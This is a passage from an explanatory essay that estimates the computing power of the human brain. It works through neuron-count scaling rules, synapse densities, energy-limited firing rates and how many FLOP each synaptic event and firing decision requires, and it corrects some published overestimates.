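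Two specialists replied. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure but recommends caution in using such estimates. Lent also stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death. That difficulty explains why the sample is small but doesn't narrow the interval. The other specialist, Christopher von Bartheld, has reviewed the history of brain cell counts. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a blog post about the exchange, he agrees that no two brains are alike but thinks rough estimates and ranges are still worth having.

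Goriely is right about the statistics, and the estimate of 86 billion neurons should be given to one significant figure at most. This hardly matters for an estimate of compute, because his widest range, 61 to 99 billion, spans a factor of 1.6 (a fifth of an order of magnitude), while Carlsmith's range for synapses per neuron spans a full order of magnitude. The neuron count for the cortex is less certain than the count for the whole brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies that found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, with individuals in the same study differing by 100% or more.

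### The rodent rule and the primate rule

Herculano-Houzel's counts show that the number of neurons in a brain depends on the species as well as the brain's size, whereas earlier comparative studies usually assumed that brains of the same size have similar numbers of neurons. The capybara, a rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while the capuchin monkey has a 52-gram brain with 3.7 billion. That is about 47 nanograms of brain per neuron in the capybara and 14 in the capuchin.

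Her explanation is that larger rodent brains have larger neurons as well as more of them, while in primates average neuron size hardly changes with brain size. Neuron size here includes all of the cell's fibres. Other brain cells keep nearly the same density in every species, so neuron size accounts for most of the difference between rodents and primates.

With M for brain mass and N for the number of neurons, the rules that she gives in 2009 are:

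- rodents (six species): M rises as N^1.550
- primates (six species, not including humans): M rises as N^1.056

Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain 35 times heavier and a primate brain 11 times heavier. *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007) first analysed the primate species, which ranged from marmosets to macaques.

Azevedo and colleagues used such rules to ask what a brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh. Their answers were over 45 kilograms for a rodent, with a body of 109 tonnes, and 1.45 kilograms for a primate, with a body of 73 kilograms. Anyone can roughly repeat the brain calculation by starting from the capybara and the capuchin:

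- rodent: 75 g × (100/1.6)^1.550 = 75 g × 608 = 45.6 kg
- primate: 52 g × (100/3.7)^1.056 = 52 g × 32.5 = 1.7 kg

The second answer is a little high because the capuchin does not lie exactly on the primate line. Human brains weigh about 1.5 kilograms, so the primate rule is close and the rodent rule is wrong by a factor of 30.

A forecaster usually needs the calculation in the other direction, from a mass to a number of neurons, which means raising the mass ratio to the power 1/b. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms:

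- rodent: 1.6 billion × (1,500/75)^(1/1.550) = 1.6 billion × 6.9 = 11 billion
- primate: 3.7 billion × (1,500/52)^(1/1.056) = 3.7 billion × 24.1 = 89 billion

Using the fitted lines, Herculano-Houzel estimates that a 1.5-kilogram brain would have 12 billion neurons in a rodent and 93 billion in a primate, nearly eight times as many. Inverting a line fitted to predict mass is not quite the best way to predict neurons, as the height example showed, but the points lie so close to these lines that it makes little difference.

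These rules do not apply to differences between people. Herculano-Houzel warns against using them within a species, and mentions preliminary data from rats of the same age in which brain size and neuron number were unrelated. The data from the five women's brains suggest the same.

### Testing the rules

The human brain was initially a fair test of the primate rule, which had been fitted to six other species before Azevedo and colleagues counted the human neurons. The rule predicted 94 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1,508 grams, and they found 86 billion, 8% fewer. The cortex had 27% fewer neurons than predicted for its mass. These deviations are similar to those of the six species used to fit the rule.

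The lower neuron count in women is still much closer to the primate rule's prediction than to the rodent rule's. The women's brains averaged 1,291 grams, for which the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion. The observed 67 billion is 17% below the primate prediction and six times the rodent one. Goriely complains that other researchers have based scaling laws on the 86 billion figure, but the 2009 primate exponent was calculated without it.

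Still, the rule is less precise than an 8% miss suggests. A rhesus macaque, from the upper end of the sample, has 6.4 billion neurons, so the prediction extends the line by more than a factor of ten, and a line through six points could easily have missed by more. The same laboratory also counted every species by the same method, so comparing the human count with the prediction can't expose an error that affects all species alike.

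Later fits are no longer independent of the human count. *Not All Brains Are Made the Same* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) covers 28 species, including 12 primates, and includes humans in the fit of the primate line. The primate exponent rose to 1.130, with a 95% interval from 1.050 to 1.211, which narrowly excludes strict proportionality. Few other species lie near the human end of the line. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a human has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla, and a gorilla about three times as many as a baboon. For the great apes, she had counted neurons only in the cerebellum, in orangutans and one gorilla, and inferred that the rest of the brain followed the primate scaling rule. Among the whole brains in the 2011 set, the baboon's is the closest to the human's on the line, with roughly one-ninth as many neurons.

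The rodent rule has changed much more. The 2011 fit, to nine rodents and a rabbit, gives an exponent of 1.499, with an interval from 1.253 to 1.746. Extrapolating from the capybara, a brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh 13 kilograms at the lower limit and 102 kilograms at the upper. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a later comparison across mammals, found that rodents share most of their scaling rules with hoofed mammals and with elephants and their relatives. It suggests that the common ancestor of these groups followed the same rules and that primates diverged from those rules. The 1.55 exponent, which first described rodents, therefore came to stand for a general mammalian pattern. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give the latest figure for non-primate mammals as a whole, which is lower, at 1.291 ± 0.041.

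This seemingly small change has a large effect at the size of a human brain. The table applies each published rule to the two questions above. The first and fourth rows are Herculano-Houzel's and Azevedo's own results, and the others follow from the printed equations.

| Rule | Species in the fit | Exponent | Brain with 100 billion neurons | Neurons in a 1.5 kg brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents, 2009 | 6 | 1.550 | 45 kg | 12 billion |
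| Rodents and rabbit, 2011 | 10 | 1.499 | 25 kg | 15 billion |
| Non-primate mammals, 2025 | dozens | 1.291 | 7.4 kg | 29 billion |
| Primates without humans, 2009 | 6 | 1.056 | 1.45 kg | 93 billion |
| Primates with humans, 2011 | 12 | 1.130 | 1.9 kg | 80 billion |

The well-known estimate of a 45-kilogram brain falls to 7.4 kilograms, which is within the range of whale brains. Humans still have more neurons than a typical mammal with a brain of the same size, but the estimated ratio falls from seven to three.

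The minke whale is a useful test because its brain weighs 2.7 kilograms and the 2025 non-primate line was fitted without it. The old rodent rule predicts about 17 billion neurons and the primate rule about 135 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 57 billion. They report a non-primate prediction of 38.7 billion, but their printed equation gives 46 billion. The count is well within the 95% prediction interval either way. It is 25 to 50% higher than the newer line predicts and more than three times what the rodent rule predicts.

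### The cerebellum problem

All the figures so far count every neuron equally, but four out of five human neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up a tenth of the brain's mass. Most of these are granule cells, which are very small and have far fewer synapses than a typical cortical neuron. If a forecaster multiplies 86 billion neurons by the number of synapses per neuron measured in the cortex, the synapse count will be too high, because most of the neurons counted are granule cells. Counting only cortical neurons would lower the estimate by a factor of 5.3, a bigger change than any in the dispute over how many neurons the human brain has.

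Combining the cortex and cerebellum also affects the scaling rules. Among non-primates, the mass of the cortex rises as the 1.576 power of its neuron count, and the mass of the cerebellum rises as the 1.225 power of its count. The whole-brain exponent of 1.291 is a blend of the two. A forecaster interested in the cortex should use the cortical rule, which still differs sharply between non-primates and primates, whose cortical exponent is 1.087.

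Whether the cerebellum distorts a comparison between two species depends on the species. Laboratory comparisons usually start with the mouse, which has about 70 million neurons. For a brain with that many neurons, the 2011 equations for rodents and rabbits predict a mass of about 0.46 grams and about 12 million neurons in the cortex. The table compares the human brain with these mouse estimates and with neuron counts from the minke whale.

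| Measure | Human ÷ mouse | Human ÷ minke whale |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 3,300 | 0.56 |
| All neurons | 1,200 | 1.5 |
| Cortical neurons | 1,300 | 5.2 |

For the mouse, the two neuron ratios are nearly the same because humans and mice, like most mammals, both have roughly four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. Mass is misleading here, since scaling up a mouse-brain estimate by mass gives a figure nearly three times as high as scaling it by neurons.

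The whale's brain has almost twice the mass of a human's but two-thirds as many neurons and a fifth as many cortical neurons, so which animal ranks higher depends on the measure. The whale has 17 neurons in its cerebellum for each one in its cortex. The brown bear, at 37 to one, and the African elephant, at 45 to one, are even further from the usual ratio. For such animals, a comparison based on whole-brain counts would mainly reflect an unusual cerebellum.

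Cortical neurons may not be the right unit either. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues treat the number of cortical neurons as the most direct predictor of an animal's mental abilities, which would put the minke whale level with macaques and baboons. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, part of a dispute about the intelligence of fossil animals, concludes that the evidence for a special contribution from neuron number is ambiguous even among primates, the group researchers have studied most. Counting only cortical neurons also leaves out the cerebellum, which would be hard to justify in an estimate of compute because a machine matching the whole brain would have to do the cerebellum's work too.

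A neuron count also leaves out the size of the neurons. The whale's cortex, including its white matter, has about 650 nanograms of tissue per neuron, and the human cortex has about 75. Some of the extra tissue is other cells, but some is longer fibres and whatever synapses they carry. Two brains with the same number of neurons could therefore have very different numbers of connections, so a compute estimate that starts from neurons has to count connections separately.

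## From neurons to synapses and spikes per second

To convert a neuron count into synaptic events per second, a forecaster needs the average number of synapses per neuron and the average firing rate.

synaptic events per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per neuron per second

The usual estimates of the synapse count span a factor of ten. The firing rates in published compute estimates range from 0.1 to 2,000 spikes per second, a factor of 20,000, so the firing rate causes far more of the disagreement.

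### Counting synapses

Researchers count synapses in a small sample of tissue and scale up. They multiply either the density of synapses by the volume of tissue, or the number of synapses per neuron by the number of neurons. The standard instrument is the electron microscope, because a synapse is only 200 to 500 nanometres across. A single slice gives a count per unit of area, and long synapses turn up in more slices than short ones, so the researcher divides by the typical length:

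density = synapses per unit of area / typical length of a synapse

With 0.1 synapses per square micrometre and a typical length of 0.35 micrometres, the density is 0.29 per cubic micrometre, or 290 million per cubic millimetre.

Two large reconstructions can be used to check the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in all. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) imaged about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex in 5,019 slices and trained software to find the synapses. The software found 149.9 million. They then checked a selection of nerve fibres by hand and found that it had missed 11% of excitatory synapses, which push the receiving neuron towards firing, and 35% of inhibitory ones, which hold it back. Their corrected total of 152.8 million looks low, since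 a simple correction for those miss rates gives about 180 million, but an error of 20% hardly matters here.

The tissue came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, whose surgeons removed it to reach a damaged area underneath. It looked normal under a light microscope, though Shapson-Coe and colleagues can't rule out subtle effects of the disease or the drugs. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* puts the number of neurons in the fragment at about 16,000, which works out at 9,500 synapses per neuron. (Many fibres in the fragment belong to neurons outside it, so this is a ratio of two densities and not a count for any particular cell.)

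The mouse dataset in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) contains 0.5 billion synapses. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports about 60,000 excitatory neurons. If those are 85 to 90% of all the neurons, there are about 7,000 synapses per neuron. The block's dimensions in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* give a volume of 0.93 cubic millimetres, so the synapse density is about half the round figure of 1 billion per cubic millimetre in *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*.

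The table compares both reconstructions with the older anatomical figures that *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) used for the human neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex.

| Tissue | Synapses per mm³ | Neurons per mm³ | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neocortex, Lennie's inputs | 700 million | 40,000 | 17,500 |
| Human temporal cortex, 2024 | 146 million | 15,000 | 9,500 |
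| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | 540 million | 75,000 | 7,000 |

Both reconstructions fall within the usual range for synapses per neuron, near its upper end. But the human fragment gives different totals for the whole cortex depending on how it is scaled up. Multiplying its synapse density by Lennie's cortical volume of 475 cubic centimetres gives 7e13 synapses. Multiplying its 9,500 synapses per neuron by the 16.3 billion neurons in the cortex gives 1.6e14. The fragment may not be typical, because it has less than half the average neuron density implied by that neuron count and volume. The higher total agrees with a 2001 study of five young men, which found an average of 1.64e14 synapses in the neocortex.

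### A cortical figure applied to the whole brain

Both reconstructions cover only the cortex, where neurons have far more synapses than the cerebellum's granule cells, so their figures can't be applied to every neuron in the brain. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* found a likely example of this mistake on Wikipedia. The entry's source estimated 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4e14 synapses in total. The entry applied 7,000 synapses per neuron to all 1e11 neurons in the brain, which gives 7e14.

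Estimates based on synapse density also depend on which volume is used. At 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, Lennie's cortical volume gives 3.3e14 synapses. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives an average whole-brain volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, which at the same density yields 9.5e14 synapses, close to the top of the usual range. Much of the extra volume is white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance fibres.

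The size of the mistake depends on how many synapses lie outside the neocortex. AI Impacts infers that the human neocortex has between a third and most of the brain's synapses. If the neocortex has 1.6e14 synapses, the whole brain would have perhaps 2e14 to 5e14, or an average of 2,000 to 6,000 for each of its 86 billion neurons.

### Synapses and energy as brains grow

To extrapolate from a mouse, the forecaster also needs to know how these quantities change with brain size. Sherwood, Miller and colleagues (2020) compared 25 primate species using a single method in *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*. They stained a protein found on the sending side of synapses and counted the stained dots in boxes of nine cubic micrometres. An average sample had 156 dots in about 70 boxes, or roughly 250 million per cubic millimetre before they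 corrected for shrinkage.

Synapse densities ranged from 195 to 362 million and showed no trend with brain mass. Neuron density fell as brain mass increased, with exponents of about −0.13 to −0.2 depending on the region and layer. If synapse density is constant while neuron density falls, each neuron must have more synapses. In these data, a tenfold heavier brain has 35 to 60% more synapses per neuron. Humans had the most synapses per neuron, but about as many as Sherwood and colleagues expected for a primate with a brain that size. Sherwood and colleagues had data from only one animal for most species.

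*Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* derives a constant synapse density across species by assuming that synapses are the same size in every species and fill a fixed share of the cortex. The size assumption holds on average. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports average synapse lengths between 0.27 and 0.46 micrometres regardless of cortical volume, although individual synapses in one area can differ in size by a factor of 30. Given the observation that neuron density varies inversely with the cube root of brain volume, the theory predicts that synapses per neuron rise as the square root of the number of neurons.

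That observation describes mammals in general, but primates depart from it. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that cortical neuron density scales as neuron number to the power −0.688 in other mammals, but only −0.150 in primates. If synapse density is constant, synapses per neuron would therefore rise as neuron number to the power 0.69 in other mammals and 0.15 in primates.

However, UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice* reports that neurons in the primate visual cortex have fewer synapses each than mouse neurons. The two large reconstructions don't support constant density either, because the mouse tissue has 3.7 times as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the human tissue. Differences in method may explain part of this. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* notes that every counting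 method misses some synapses and reports some false ones, at rates that are sometimes unknown.

The table shows what each assumption predicts for the human cortex, starting from a mouse with 7,000 synapses per neuron and 1,300 times fewer cortical neurons than a human.

| Assumption | Synapses per human neuron | Synapses in human cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Same number per neuron | 7,000 | 1.1e14 |
| Same density, with the measured human volume | 16,000 | 2.6e14 |
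| Number per neuron rises as N^0.15 | 21,000 | 3.3e14 |
| Number per neuron rises as N^0.5 | 250,000 | 4.1e15 |

Measurements put the human cortex at around 1.6e14 synapses, so the first two assumptions each give an estimate within a factor of two. The square-root rule's estimate is too high by a factor of 25. Using that rule is the same mistake as applying the rodent rule for neurons to a human brain.

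Energy use also matters because it limits how much a brain can signal. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If energy use scales with neuron count, a human brain uses about 1,200 times as much energy as a mouse brain.

Karbowski (2013), in *The metabolic cost of maintaining a synapse during development*, divided energy use by the number of synapses instead. Energy use per synapse stays about the same from birth to adulthood within a species but differs between species. It is about 7,000 glucose molecules per second in primate cortex and five times as many in the visual cortex of cats and rats. If energy use per neuron is the same across species, a primate neuron should have about five times as many synapses as a rat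 neuron, which is hard to reconcile with the Chicago result.

The conflict may come from the synapse counts. Lennie's figures for glucose use and synapse density imply about 5,700 glucose molecules per synapse per second, close to Karbowski's value for primates. Using the synapse density of the 2024 human fragment instead gives about 28,000, which removes most of the difference from rats.

### What the energy supply allows

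The best-known estimate of the average firing rate comes from energy and involves no recordings of spikes. Cells pay for their activity with ATP, a molecule that carries energy, and Lennie asked how many spikes the human cortex could afford:

1. He assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, half of which fail to pass on any given spike.
2. He added up the ATP needed to recover from one spike. Currents in the receiving neurons cost 1.2 billion molecules, sending the pulse through the neuron's own fibres 0.9 billion, and releasing and recycling the chemical messenger 0.2 billion. With rounding, the total is 2.4 billion, or 3.3 times the cost in a rat.
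3. Brain scans show that the cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, that supplies 3.4e21 ATP per minute.
4. About half of this, 1.7e21, drives the pumps that move sodium and potassium back across cell membranes.
5. The pumps need 1.3e21 just to maintain the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells. After rounding, 3.9e20 per minute remains for spikes.
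6. Each spike costs the pumps 2.2 billion ATP, and there are 19 billion cortical neurons. Dividing gives 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

Lennie counts 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal. Because the budget allows an average of only one spike per neuron every six seconds, just one neuron in 312 could send such a signal at any moment, and all the others would have to be silent.

The 0.16 is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the inputs. Lennie's supplement suggests that a single input can change it substantially, although he writes that no single source of uncertainty has a large effect. If the pumps take 40% of the energy instead of half, the rate falls to 0.02. At 60% it rises to 0.30, and with the highest published figure for glucose use it reaches 0.51. Less reliable synapses or thicker fibres change it by a factor of less than two. Setting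 several inputs at once to values that raise the rate gives 0.94.

Later research also lowered the estimate of the energy needed to send a spike. The review *Synapses* explains that the original rat energy budget relied on squid nerve fibres, which waste more energy than those of vertebrates. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a revised rodent figure of 1.19e8 ATP per spike, about a third of the value used in the human estimate. Using this figure raises the average firing rate only from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second.

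The upper limits are more reliable than the average because they depend mainly on the energy each spike uses, not on the small amount of energy left over. On Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. With the generous inputs, the whole-brain limit rises to 3.1 spikes per second.

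Extending the argument beyond the cortex is harder. AI Impacts assumed that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. With the neocortex at 80% of the brain's volume and 44% of its energy use, this gives 0.29 spikes per second for the whole brain. Lennie, however, put the cortex at about 37% of the brain, and using his figure gives 0.13. A rough calculation in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* starts from 10 watts of brain power and gives about 1 spike per second.

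### Why recordings give higher rates

Electrode recordings usually show neurons firing faster than this. AI Impacts cites averages of about 4 and 9 spikes per second in the visual cortex of cats, and 14 to 18 in macaques. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* uses a baseline of about 25 for neurons in the auditory cortex, but warns that large, fast-firing cells probably dominate such recordings.

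An electrode detects a neuron only when it fires, and studies that AI Impacts reviewed suggest that about 90% of neurons fire too rarely for these experiments to detect. If the detectable 10% average 4 spikes per second and the rest are nearly silent, the true average is about 0.4. Applying the same correction to the cat and macaque figures gives 0.3 to 1.8 spikes per second, which overlaps with the energy-based estimates.

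Researchers can't yet measure the average firing rate of human neurons by recording all of them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has captured more than 90% of the neurons in any organism's brain at once while resolving single spikes. The energy argument is therefore the better guide to the human average. AI Impacts uses 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, partly because Lennie treats 0.94 as an overestimate, and notes that 10 per second would add an order of magnitude to the top of his range.

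Firing rates from rodents don't apply to humans. The traditional energy budget for rat cortex assumes 4 spikes per second, 25 times Lennie's average for humans. A human spike uses more energy than a rat spike, and a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose as a gram of rat cortex. Using the rat rate for humans would overstate synaptic events by a factor of 25, or about 4 if the generous estimate of 0.94 spikes per second is right.

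Many older compute estimates assume about 100 spikes per second. In a 1998 estimate listed by Carlsmith, Nick Bostrom multiplied 1e11 neurons by 5,000 synapses and 100 signals per second to get 5e16 synaptic events per second. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same inputs give 5e13 to 5e14. Neurons in a monkey's cortex can briefly reach 100 spikes per second during a task, but averaging that rate would raise the human cortex's energy use 79-fold, to about 700 watts, while the whole human brain uses 20 watts.

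### A 2025 estimate built on maximum rates

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, made a more extreme version of this error. They propose that the brain processes information in spherical clusters of neurons, and they estimate its computing power as

FLOP/s = neurons × FLOP per spike × spikes per neuron per second

They set the FLOP per spike at roughly the number of synapses per neuron, 1,000 to 10,000. For the firing rate, they use 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the inverse of the refractory period (the short time after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again). This is the maximum rate for one neuron, and they apply it to all 86 billion. The table repeats the calculation with average rates.

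| | Neurons | FLOP per spike | Spikes per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, low | 8.6e10 | 1e3 | 1,000 | 8.6e16 |
| Published, high | 8.6e10 | 1e4 | 2,000 | 1.72e18 |
| Average rate, low | 8.6e10 | 1e3 | 0.1 | 8.6e12 |
| Average rate, high | 8.6e10 | 1e4 | 1 | 8.6e14 |

The published range is 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s. The corrected range is 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s, lower by a factor of 10,000 at the bottom and 2,000 at the top. The upper figure is still too high, because it is calculated with 10,000 synapses for every neuron in the brain.

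Ma and Guo's own simulations don't support the rates. The highest rate they report for any cluster is about 340 spikes per second. They also cite Lennie's article for the power the brain uses for computing and communication, about 3 watts. Based on that article's figures for the energy used per spike, the cortex alone would need around 7 kilowatts for its neurons to fire at 1,000 spikes per second.

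The abstract gives an even higher figure, 6.24e18 FLOP/s, from a different calculation. Ma and Guo divide an estimated storage capacity of about 7.5e18 bytes by the time and the number of bits needed for each operation. To get that capacity, they assume that a neuron can distinguish moments 5.39e-44 seconds apart, which is the Planck time and, in their view, the physical limit on measuring time. A spike, by contrast, lasts about a thousandth of a second. Correcting the firing rate does not fix this figure, and there is no biological reason to accept it.

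### One energy budget for synapses and spikes

Forecasters usually choose the synapse count and the firing rate separately and multiply the two high values to get an upper bound. But every spike has to be paid for at every synapse where it has an effect. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* writes the energy use of the cortex as

glucose use = a₀ + a₁·r + b·ρ·f

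Here r is the average firing rate, ρ is the density of synapses and f is the rate at which spikes arrive at them. The constant a₀ is the energy used at rest, and a₁ and b scale the energy used in the other two terms. With a fixed supply of glucose, a higher ρ allows fewer spikes.

The table uses Lennie's numbers to show how strong the trade-off is. It varies only the number of synapses, and keeps the energy available for spikes and the energy needed to send a pulse through a neuron's own fibres at his best estimates.

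| Synapses per neuron | Affordable spikes per second | Synaptic events per second in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.27 | 2.5e13 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 3.9e13 |
| 17,500 | 0.16 | 5.2e13 |
| 35,000 | 0.10 | 6.5e13 |

Seven times as many synapses produce only 2.6 times as many events. The true increase would be smaller still, because extra synapses need extra membrane, which uses energy even at rest.

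This puts the top of Carlsmith's range, 1e15 synaptic events per second, in doubt. He mentions in a note that high synapse counts may be incompatible with high firing rates. By Lennie's figures, each event uses about 137,000 ATP molecules, including its share of the ATP used to send the pulse. So 1e15 events per second would use slightly more ATP than the whole brain makes, leaving none for resting cells. The bottom of the range is harder to rule out, because the rate the brain can sustain drops sharply if the pumps get a little less of the energy.

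The shared energy budget also makes extrapolation from a mouse less sensitive to the disputed synapse exponents. If Herculano-Houzel is right that energy per neuron is nearly constant across species, neurons in a species with more synapses per neuron have to fire less often. Synaptic events per second would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, even if the number of synapses per neuron varies.

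## From synaptic events to FLOP

The human brain has roughly 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. To convert that into FLOP/s, a forecaster has to decide how many FLOP it takes to reproduce one event, how many it takes to compute whether a neuron fires, and how many to add for learning.

### The case for one FLOP per event

When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane. The size of the change is the synapse's weight. If nothing else about the event matters, a program can reproduce it by adding the weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP.

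Artificial neural networks use two FLOP per connection, a multiplication and an addition. But a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the multiplication would always be by 1 or 0, and a program can skip it. The numbers that pass between artificial units are more like firing rates, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. If it needs ten, two FLOP per connection is equivalent to 0.2 FLOP per synaptic event.

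The addition doesn't have to be precise either. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. Carlsmith cites estimates of 6 or 7 bits for a neuron's voltage and at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse. Other researchers think some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

Real synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any chemical messenger at a given release site ranges from under 10% to over 90%. A program could imitate this by drawing a random number, which Paul Christiano expected to take little compute. Most network models leave this randomness out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith it is still an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

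### The case for up to 100

A spike affects the receiving neuron over some milliseconds, as channels in the membrane open and then close. A second spike that arrives soon after the first adds to what is left of its effect, which can alter the timing of the neuron's firing. In a 2010 estimate that Carlsmith discusses, Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for a response lasting 20 milliseconds, or two FLOP per millisecond.

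Sarpeshkar's lower bound for the whole brain, including learning and firing decisions, was 6e16 FLOP/s. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and 5 spikes per second, or 1.2e15 synaptic events per second, so the bound amounts to 50 FLOP per event. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 50 FLOP per event gives 1.2e15 to 1.2e16 FLOP/s.

Learning requires additional compute because synapses change strength with experience. Under the simplest rules, called Hebbian, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more complex model of a synapse, with several interacting variables, which may keep new memories from overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates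 that it takes 2 to 30 times as much compute as a synapse with one variable. Some training methods would take far more, but he had not yet heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

Slow changes take little compute to simulate, even if each one is complicated. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. If 5% of 1e15 human synapses changed every two weeks, there would be about 4e7 changes per second. At a million FLOP per change, simulating them would take 4e13 FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

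Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 FLOP per event to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 with a margin, and used 100 again for learning. He describes his low and high choices as neither principled nor fully independent, so 100 is not a measured maximum. Ray Kurzweil, for example, used a higher figure in 2005, allowing 1,000 calculations per event to account for interactions between inputs.

### Charging by the event or by the clock

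All of these allowances apply only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead advance in fixed steps and update every synapse at each step, whether or not it has received anything. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update:

- by the clock: 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s
- by the event: 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s

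The two counts differ by a factor equal to the number of steps per second divided by the firing rate, or 1,000 at one spike per second and 10,000 at 0.1. Counting operations at every time step also removes the firing rate from the calculation, so the long dispute over how often neurons fire would not affect the answer, but the length of the step would. Owls can detect differences of less than 10 microseconds in the timing of sounds. If the whole brain needed steps that short, the total would rise to 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

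Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap counts computation at every time step rather than only when a spike arrives, which is one reason its figure for spiking neurons is so much higher than Carlsmith's. Much of this computation is avoidable. A weight that stays the same between spikes doesn't need updating, and an effect that fades at a known rate can be calculated all at once when the next spike arrives. Updating a synapse at every time step makes sense only if something there keeps changing unpredictably between spikes, as some theories of learning might require.

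Simulators can also mix the two methods. Carlsmith cites a 2009 cortical simulator that updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived, and his own budget counts FLOP the same way.

### The cost of deciding to fire

Although synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, neurons add a lot to the FLOP estimate if it counts synaptic computation per event and neuronal computation per time step. The table scales up some neuron models that Carlsmith compares.

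| Neuron model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 1.2e17 |
| Deep network copy of a neuron | 2e7 | 1 ms | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| Detailed model with many compartments | perhaps 1e9 | 0.1 ms | perhaps 1e13 | perhaps 1e24 |

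The threshold unit adds up its inputs and produces an output only if the total is high enough, much like a unit in an artificial network. The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to follow the flow of different ions through the membrane. Eugene Izhikevich's model has just two equations, but he reports that it reproduces the firing patterns of real neurons that simpler models miss. (The operation counts for both also come from Izhikevich, and Carlsmith had not checked them.)

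These totals also depend on how often the program computes the firing decision. Sarpeshkar appears to count one millisecond of a Hodgkin-Huxley model, about 1,200 FLOP, only when a neuron fires. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, simulating 1e11 neurons would then take 1.2e13 to 1.2e14 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times less than the figure in the table for the same equations.

The evidence on which model is good enough is mixed. In one review, simple models correctly predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex. But the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branches where most inputs arrive. Researchers also can't say how accurate a prediction has to be without knowing what the neuron is for. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin-Huxley is probably more than the brain's tasks require, and uses it for the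 top of his range. He expects many computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter to agree, though some experts he consulted favoured higher figures.

Dendrites are the main reason to doubt the simple models, because inputs on the same branch can interact before they reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the branching shape limits the cost. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear operation, such as applying a threshold:

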